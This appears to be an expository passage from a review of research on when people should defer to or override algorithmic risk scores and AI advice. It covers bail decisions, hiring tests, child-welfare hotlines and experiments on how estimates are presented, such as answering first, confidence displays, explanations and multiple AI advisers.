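The tool makes similar recommendations for violent and nonviolent felonies, but judges decided the two kinds of cases differently. Many judges seem to have reacted to the charge itself, and perhaps to a fear of violence, which the tool isn't designed to predict. Decisions also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations 72% of the time in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn, and 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

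Judges were also more likely to reject a release recommendation when the defendant had unstable housing, or earlier warrants or convictions. The tool's score already included all of these factors, so some judges may have counted them twice, as participants did in Green and Chen's experiments.

How often judges departed from the tool's recommendations varied by the defendant's race. The tool recommended release for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases, judges released 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. These figures don't adjust for differences between the cases, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from race itself.

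### What a follow rate leaves open

New York judges followed 30% of the tool's release recommendations in violent felony cases, so they do not all routinely defer to it. The averages could still hide individual judges who do.

The figures also don't measure how much the tool influenced the judges who agreed with it. The Dane County judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations the judge didn't see. New York has no comparable group of judges working without the tool, so nobody knows how much of the 83% agreement with its misdemeanour recommendations was due to the tool.

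The rates don't show whether the departures were sound either. The New York researchers didn't watch the hearings or ask judges for their reasons, so they can't distinguish a judge who knew the defendant had just threatened a witness from one who counted the defendant's old warrants twice.

Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This suggests that many detentions by judges who seldom followed the tool did little for public safety. However, the study compares groups of judges, and a judge who detains too many people may still be right about some of them.

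## Field evidence on whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a risk tool may know something about the defendant that the tool doesn't use, or she may only be reacting to a frightening charge. Outcomes can help show which is more likely. Suppose a tool gives 100 defendants the same score and recommends releasing all of them, but a judge detains 20. If she has useful extra information, those 20 should be riskier than the 80 she releases. If they are no riskier, her choices identified risk no better than picking 20 defendants at random.

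### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody can observe what the 20 detained defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 12 of the 80 people she released (15%) missed court or were arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. If 20 of the original 100 would have done so if released, that includes 8 of the 20 she detained (40%), and she chose well. If only 15 of the 100 would have done so, that includes 3 of the 20 she detained (15%), and her overrides achieved nothing. The court's records would be the same in both cases.

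The tool's own estimate can't show whether overriding it improved a decision, because its developers derived it from data on people whom judges had released. It may be wrong for the kind of people judges detain.

If the court assigns cases by rota, other judges' decisions can help show what her detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a colleague gets 100 very similar defendants and releases them all. If 15 of them commit misconduct, then about 15 of hers would have too if she had released everyone, and her 20 overrides were no better than choosing 20 defendants at random. Few judges release everyone, but researchers can extrapolate from those who come close. For example, if misconduct is 12% among people released by judges who release 80%, and 14% for judges who release 90%, a straight line through those points reaches 16% at 100%.

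Judges also differ in how much risk they accept. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may agree with it about who is riskiest and simply have a lower decision threshold. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, set this difference aside by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the tool had chosen the same number to release

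Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, with mixed scores, and 14 of the 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to 12 cases (15%), her discretion raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who releases the 80 lowest-scoring defendants when the tool recommends releasing 90 has an effect of zero by this measure.

### A city where most judges did worse than the tool

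Angelova and colleagues applied this test in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. State law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

The judge received a report on each defendant with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The report also contained facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges usually decided from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of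 what the judges knew.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. This is how their decisions compared with two simple rules:

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 83% | 15.9% |
| Following the tool's recommendation | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Releasing everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

*Figures from Angelova and colleagues. The last two misconduct rates are estimates.*

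At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of about 28 points. They report the same 90% in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

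Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but increased the total amount of misconduct. Under the judges' decisions, about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 15 if all had been released. If those figures are right, only about 9% of the people the judges detained would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those they released. But the estimate for releasing everyone (14.7% in the table) has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the rate among detained people could be anything from zero to about 20%.

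The 90% figure depends on extending the line to defendants whom few judges released. Without using the differences between judges, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Replacing the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model raised the share to 95%.

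Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the tool's in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The Dane County judge imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the tool would have, and so may belong to a similar minority. However, the researchers there did not compare the judge and the tool at equal release rates.

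### What the better judges did differently

A single judge's result is too noisy to classify her with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher under low-skill judges than under the tool, and 1.5 points lower under high-skill judges.

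The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and did not differ clearly in experience, gender, race or political affiliation. Only a career in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Both groups also used the tool's inputs in much the same way, and both seemed to count some of them twice. For example, the score already included whether someone was on probation or parole, but among people with the same score, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those who were.

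To see what else the judges were using, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The predictions show how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits to only those facts. The two groups' predicted decisions led to almost identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the tool's. The high-skill judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones and the low-skill judges' were worse, so information the tool didn't have seems to have helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

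Differences in how judges responded to details in the reports explain only a small part of the gap. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is strongly related to risk. They were more willing to release people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though such factors predict misconduct.

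Low-skill judges also seem to have overreacted to crimes by other defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of a defendant accused of committing a homicide or other serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the accused. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' barely changed. Across all judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. The people released in the meantime were no less likely to commit misconduct, which suggests that the judges had not become better at spotting risk. The difference between low-skill and high-skill judges is only just larger than chance might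 produce.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while low-skill judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. In court, low-skill judges set money bail more often, and high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

This last difference complicates the explanation because the test assumes that a defendant's behaviour on release does not depend on the judge. If treatment and supervision prevent some misconduct, part of high-skill judges' advantage may come from these measures rather than from better judgement about whom to release.

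### Whether the judges had other goals

Judges would also look unskilled if they were good at something the researchers didn't measure. For example, a judge who cares mainly about preventing violence might accept many missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

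A trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of racial groups doesn't explain the judges' poor results. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool in release rates among people equally likely to commit misconduct, and those judges also tended to be more accurate than other judges.

The researchers also checked whether judges were favouring some kinds of defendant for reasons the law doesn't allow. They divided cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

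These checks make it unlikely that different goals account for most of the result, but they can't rule out goals that cut across the subgroups. A judge might release a man because he is the only person caring for his mother, which the test counts as a mistake if he misses court. A judge might also detain a woman because she might otherwise die of an overdose, which the test counts as a mistake if she would have appeared. The law in this city supports counting these decisions as mistakes. Angelova and colleagues think the test would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may also consider blame and punishment.

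### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face a similar problem, because they never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers were told whether each applicant scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed, because the firms spent heavily on training people who then left.

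Using the test increased the average time that hires stayed in the job by about 15%. To find out whether managers' discretion improved hiring, the researchers counted exceptions, such as hiring someone from the middle group when an applicant from the top group was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful about the applicants, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

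Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour at firms that recorded it and concluded that the managers were probably not accepting earlier departures in exchange for faster work. Some apparent exceptions may not have been the manager's choice, for instance if the top-scoring applicant had already taken another job. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

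In the bail study, by contrast, judges who overrode the tool more often did not do noticeably worse. Limiting overrides might improve a firm's hiring, but in court it would restrict the best judges as much as the worst.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine. Abaluck and colleagues found that when doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, differences in how much patients stood to benefit usually did not justify the departure. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't fit.

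### Child-welfare staff and miscalculated scores

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from a child-abuse hotline, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. According to a summary in an earlier draft of a paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), staff were more likely to override recommendations that the system had calculated incorrectly.

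The fault created an accidental planted-error experiment with real families and staff doing their normal jobs. It shows that the staff were not simply accepting whatever number appeared. They must have been using other information, perhaps including some of the records the system had misread.

The hotline study doesn't show that staff overrides would improve on a tool that worked properly. A miscalculated score can plainly conflict with the file, such as a very low score for a family with a long history of serious reports. When a tool has used the right facts and still rates a case differently from the person, the person has no such clue that something is wrong. People could therefore be good at catching faults and still do worse than the tool in ordinary disagreements, as most of the judges in the bail study did. Angelova and colleagues also point out that the hotline study can't measure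 how much the overrides changed the accuracy of decisions.

### Reasons for departing from a score

Outcome data give only indirect evidence of why people depart from a score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Many were pretrial officers, who interview defendants, calculate the scores and send them to the judge. In Virginia, an officer can formally override the tool's recommendation by giving written reasons. Under state guidelines, officers should do this in no more than 15% of cases.

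Some officers wanted to prevent outcomes that the tool doesn't predict. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests. One officer described a homeless defendant who used heroin every day and had no family or friends. She feared he would die if released, so she overrode recommendations to release people like him.

Other officers were protecting themselves. One never recommended bond for people accused of sexual offences against children, even though they often had no criminal record, because of how that would look. Another preferred to "let the judge override me" in rape cases, so he recommended detention and left any decision to release to the judge.

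A third kind of reason was doubt about whether the tool had enough information. When a man with no criminal record was charged with arson, officers at one agency accepted the recommendation to release him but added a plan for community services. They felt they could learn too little about him from his lack of a record, though the tool had counted it in his favour.

Officers could also change a result without recording an override. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, he would change the answers about employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers if he thought they were legitimate. Two officers in the same agency defined employment differently, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30. These practices are a problem for any test that compares people with the same score, because the score may already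 reflect an officer's opinion. A judge who follows the recommendation may be following that opinion more than the tool's calculation.

Riley also notes that child-welfare workers may have no guidance on what to do when they disagree with a tool. She cites research by Cheng and colleagues suggesting that workers' overrides may reduce racial disparities.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, who often described evidence they thought the tool had missed or misjudged. One judge worried that the score left out weapons, and Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine. The same judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history that she thought mattered little.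 She used information the tool lacked in the first case, but in the second she disagreed with how much weight the tool gave to information they both had.

Some of the reasons judges gave for using a score also had little to do with its accuracy. One relied on it most when he had no time to read the file. Another said he sometimes cited it to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Many hearings that Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case.

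Esthappan argues that judges suffer politically if they override a score to release someone who then commits a crime, but not if they override a score to detain someone.

Neither Riley nor Esthappan could check these accounts against what happened to the defendants, and people may leave out reasons that make them look bad. The admissions about appearances and blame are more believable because they don't flatter the people who made them.

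### Which departures are reasoned dissent

The judge used private information when she detained the man with the extended magazine, which is the clearest case of reasoned dissent. Her decision about the 62-year-old also qualifies, even if she was wrong about how much an old record matters. Outcome data can show whether a judge's assessments like these are accurate on average over hundreds of cases, but not whether she was right about either man.

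Reasoned dissent can therefore make decisions worse. A low-skill judge who detains someone for having an out-of-state address has looked at the case and reached her own view of the risk. The outcome test measures how good such views are, not whether a judge has formed one.

The officer who feared that a heroin user would die disagreed about which harms matter, not about the tool's estimate, which she may have fully accepted. The effect of such a concern on outcome data depends on how widely a person applies it. If a judge is more cautious about everyone, comparing judges at equal release rates removes the difference. But if she is more cautious only about people who use heroin, she will detain some who would have come to court, and she will look like a poor judge of risk in the data. So will an officer who worries about how a release will look, but only when the charge is a sexual offence.

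Distrust counts as reasoned dissent only when it leads someone to examine the case. For example, a judge who thinks a tool gives too much weight to unemployment, and so looks at why a defendant has no job, has a reason that applies to that defendant. Outcomes alone can't distinguish a judge who ignores every score and decides at random from one who studies every file but relies on the wrong details, because neither will do better than a lottery.

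If a judge decides to release a defendant and then cites the score to satisfy the victim, she is neither deferring to the score nor dissenting from it, because she would have made the same decision without it. Researchers can't tell from the records or the outcomes whether she decided this way or relied only on the score.

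## Experiments on changing how the estimate is presented

A court or hospital can try to improve how its staff use a model by changing what they see rather than the model itself. It can hide the estimate until they have answered, present it in another form, tell them how often the model is wrong, explain its output or show them several models. Most experiments on these changes try to stop people from accepting wrong outputs. But anything that makes people follow a model less will do that, even if they reject outputs at random, so researchers also need to check whether people still accept correct ones.

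### Answering before seeing the estimate

A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 70%" before she opens the X-ray may look only for signs of pneumonia, or may not look very hard. If she has to record her own answer before she sees the model's, she can't copy it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down. They showed 199 people on Mechanical Turk photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and with what. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

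When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people accepted its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the slower designs. The slower designs also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got the same meals right 49% of the time, so the slower designs removed only part of the harm. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same in the immediate and slower designs (56% and 57%). The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought rather than from answering first specifically.

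Participants rated the slower designs as more complex. The benefit may depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole task right 11% of the time with the slower designs and 2% with the immediate ones. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

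Professionals may behave differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them.

The vets who answered first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and everyone said so. When the AI flagged a finding, the vets who answered first included it in 65% of their diagnoses, compared with 71% for the others. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong.

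Answering first didn't take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual vets varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Once the vets had recorded a diagnosis, they seldom changed it. They revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. This would have been sensible if they had usually been right, but the published figures suggest otherwise. In the end they disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings, and exactly one side was right each time. For the AI to be 94% accurate overall and the vets 90%, it must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. ("Right" here means agreeing with at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists, whose own opinions often differed.)

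Answering before seeing the model's estimate protects independent judgment, because the person forms a view from the case alone and can then see where the model disagrees. But it can also entrench a mistake, since someone who has committed to an answer may look for evidence that she was right or may not want to reopen a case she thought she had finished. A doctor who has overlooked a fracture and written "no fracture" needs the model's help more than most, but she has a reason to resist it. The vets who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful.

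In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge guilt in three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, while the other gave theirs first. In this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw the rating first. However, all seven statements in a case pointed towards the same verdict, so an attentive participant could tell that the rating was wrong. A judge who sees an estimated 20% risk of rearrest rarely has such clear evidence that the estimate is wrong.

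Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and either confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree 3.2% of the time. They never have to state their own view. Asking for it before they see the tool's assessment would at least show how often the two match.

### Counts, flags and displayed confidence

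People who misread a model's hit rate as the probability that a flag is correct may do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag possible fraud. Two percent of claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of those and 5% of honest claims.

Instead of these percentages, the office could tell a case worker that out of 1,000 claims, 20 are fraudulent and the model flags 16 of them. The other 980 are honest, and the model flags 49 of those. She can see that only 16 of the 65 flagged claims, or about one in four, are fraudulent. The percentages imply the same answer, but the counts already include the base rate, so she doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule.

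The radiologists in Branch and colleagues' experiment still neglected the base rate when each rate was also shown as a count. But they had to combine the rates themselves, whereas a case worker who is told "16 of the 65 flagged claims" only has to do one division. Much of the benefit of using counts may come from doing the calculation for people.

With a calibrated probability, there is no such calculation to simplify. A court could replace "20%" with "20 of every 100 people with this score", which might remind a judge that the defendant is one of a group. She still couldn't tell from the new wording whether the score already includes his pending charge.

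Adding a flag to a probability can change decisions even though the flag conveys almost no new information. In the study of dog X-rays, vets saw the AI's probability for every finding, plus a red triangle when the probability was 60% or higher. Vets who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings it put at 55% to 59%, but 48% of those it put at 60% to 65%. After adjusting for the probability, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the share of findings reported jumped by 24 percentage points at the 60% threshold.

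Some of that jump may come from the X-rays. The vets who answered first also showed a jump of 11 points, although they made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect. That effect resembles the effect of Kentucky's bail law, which added a recommendation to a risk label that judges could already use.

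Designers also display a model's confidence so that people will be more careful when it is low. This number is often the output of a neural network's last layer, which isn't necessarily calibrated, though Mikhaylova and colleagues note that people commonly interpret it as a probability. In the meals experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and explanation.

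Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other experiments, where, when a model expressed less certainty, people became less confident but followed its suggestions just as often. They also cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that people's confidence in their own decisions tends to match the model's.

Once people have seen a model's estimate, their confidence is a poor guide to when to defer, because the estimate may have changed it. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, sees that the model gives it a 95% probability and becomes 90% sure. If she then treats her own certainty as a further reason to trust the model, she counts its output twice. A hospital that asks for her confidence only after she has seen the estimate can't tell how much of that confidence came from the model.

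Language models can express uncertainty in words. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced excessive agreement. Such phrases can help people decide which answers to check only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. If every answer began that way, people could only become more cautious about all of them.

### Telling people how accurate the model is

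A person who doesn't know how her accuracy compares with a model's can't tell when to follow it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told Australian students how their accuracy compared with an algorithm's in a task where the more accurate of the two varied from case to case. The students judged whether dots were drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy patterns and 52% on hard ones, little better than chance. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, so the best strategy was to ignore it on easy patterns and always follow it on hard ones.

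In one experiment, 162 students knew that the algorithm was 70% accurate and could request its answer, which added a one-second delay. They requested it for about 8% of the easy patterns and 30% to 40% of the hard ones. In the next experiment, 65 students also saw the algorithm's score beside their own after each block of trials. They requested its help on about half of the hard patterns and got 64% of those patterns right, compared with 61% in the previous experiment. They would have got 70% right by always following the algorithm. Telling some of them the best strategy made no clear difference.

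The side-by-side scores may not have caused the improvement. The second of these experiments also introduced a new bonus scheme, and everyone in it saw the scores, so there was no comparison group.

The students knew which kind of pattern they needed help with, but they could not tell when the algorithm was wrong about a hard pattern. When they asked for its answer, they usually accepted it whether it was right or wrong. This was reasonable, since they could hardly see the movement. A doctor may find this strategy harder to apply, because patients don't come in two obvious levels of difficulty and she seldom gets a score for each patient.

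People may also ignore a comparison they don't like. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which participants looked at students' grades and guessed who had made the honours roll. The participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned some of them that people who tried to beat it did worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. Those who got feedback departed from it more.

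The wording of accuracy information can also affect how much people rely on an AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of error. Participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's error when they later worked without it. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over.

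The two descriptions are equivalent, so neither gave participants extra help in identifying the wrong suggestions. Mentioning errors may have made them examine the samples more carefully, which would help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or it may have made them more reluctant to follow any suggestion. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song in which either description made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations than giving no accuracy information did, with no difference between the two descriptions. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

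### Explanations

An explanation could help someone reject a wrong output by revealing faulty reasoning. The meals experiment was a favourable test of this, because the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and its errors came from missing the one with the most carbohydrates. If it missed the rice, rice would be absent from the list, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake. Yet people who immediately saw the suggestion and explanation chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time in such cases.

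Everyone who had the AI's help could see an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped or hurt. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. The slower designs may have worked by giving people a reason to look at the list.

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations helped and others in which they failed to reduce over-reliance or even increased it. One of the latter, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), tested deliberately biased models. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Similarly, participants in the more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them.

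Software usually produces an explanation for a wrong output as readily as for a right one, which is part of the difficulty. An explanation that points to a shadow on an X-ray may persuade a radiologist who has already seen the shadow, even though it gives her no new evidence. Listing the model's inputs wouldn't necessarily help either, since the Danish physicians counted the dipstick result twice even when they knew the tool had used it.

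### Several models at once

People might notice an error in one model's prediction if they also see predictions from a second or third. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this by varying how many AIs advised each participant. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. When predicting strangers' incomes, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three AIs also helped people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, but did not clearly help them predict whether defendants would reoffend. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task, although participants had more explanations to read.

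Bayes' rule helps explain why more advisers may add so little. Suppose the advisers are independent, each is right 70% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and opposing votes cancel out. The probability that the majority is right therefore depends only on the size of its lead:

odds that the majority is right = (7/3)^(votes for − votes against)

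| Vote | Lead | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0, 2–1 or 3–2 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 3 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% |

*Calculated for independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time.*

Seeing a 3–2 vote didn't make participants more accurate than they were in their first answers, and it lowered their confidence in the income and reoffending tasks. Such a vote is no better than the opinion of a single adviser. Participants gave more weight to unanimous advice. In the reoffending task, people who disagreed with three unanimous AIs switched to the AIs' answer 56% of the time, compared with 28% when the AIs split 2–1. With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38%, even though a 4–1 vote from independent advisers would be strong evidence.

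These AIs were not independent, because they had learned from the same past cases and read the same profiles. Their unanimous agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the extreme case, three copies of one model always agree. If the model is right 70% of the time, all three copies are wrong in 30% of cases, compared with 2.7% for three independent models with the same accuracy. Treating the copies as separate opinions would be another case of double counting.

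Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often people would see such disagreements. Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a panel of independent advisers becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided that each adviser is right more often than not. But a larger panel is more likely to include at least two advisers on each side, which the researchers call visible dissent. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the user sees visible dissent in about 61% of cases.

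When advisers are right less than 80% of the time, adding more of them eventually makes a visible split more likely than a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 advisers. The majority of such a panel is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6, so users are right to trust a narrow majority less.

Sasahara and colleagues also predict that people will find advice harder to reconcile as dissent grows, and that visible splits may make them rely too little on a correct majority. These predictions rest on an assumption the researchers have not tested. The probabilities follow from the mathematics, but only if the advisers are independent and equally accurate.

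### Better discrimination or a change in overall reliance

For some of these changes, the published results show how well people did when the AI was right and, separately, when it was wrong. A change that makes people better at telling these cases apart improves their performance in one case more than it reduces it in the other.

| Change | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
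|---|---|---|
| Slower designs, meals | 72% → 67% | 8% → 27% |
| Answering first, dog X-rays | 96% → 94% | 62% → 66% |
| Highlighted words, hotel reviews | 30% → 39% | 72% → 69% |
| Unanimous instead of 2–1 vote, reoffending | 31% → 54% | 75% → 42% |

*Figures from Buçinca and colleagues (72% and 67% calculated from their averages), Fogliato and colleagues (findings on which radiologists usually agree), Schemmer and colleagues, and Tsuchiya and Baba. The last two rows count only cases where the person disagreed with the AI at first.*

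The slower designs in the meals experiment show the clearest improvement in discrimination. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model seems to have helped slightly with hotel reviews. The changes among the vets are too small to distinguish from chance. Unanimity among the AIs mainly made people follow them more, whether the AIs were right or wrong. That can still be useful, because unanimous panels are usually right more often than divided ones. The students in Liang and colleagues' study were selective in a similar way. They relied on the algorithm for the kind of pattern where it was better than they were, but they couldn't spot its individual errors.

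People can get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and still make less accurate decisions overall. In the meals experiment, the slower designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the gains and losses almost cancelled. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the slower designs would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. They would improve it only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.
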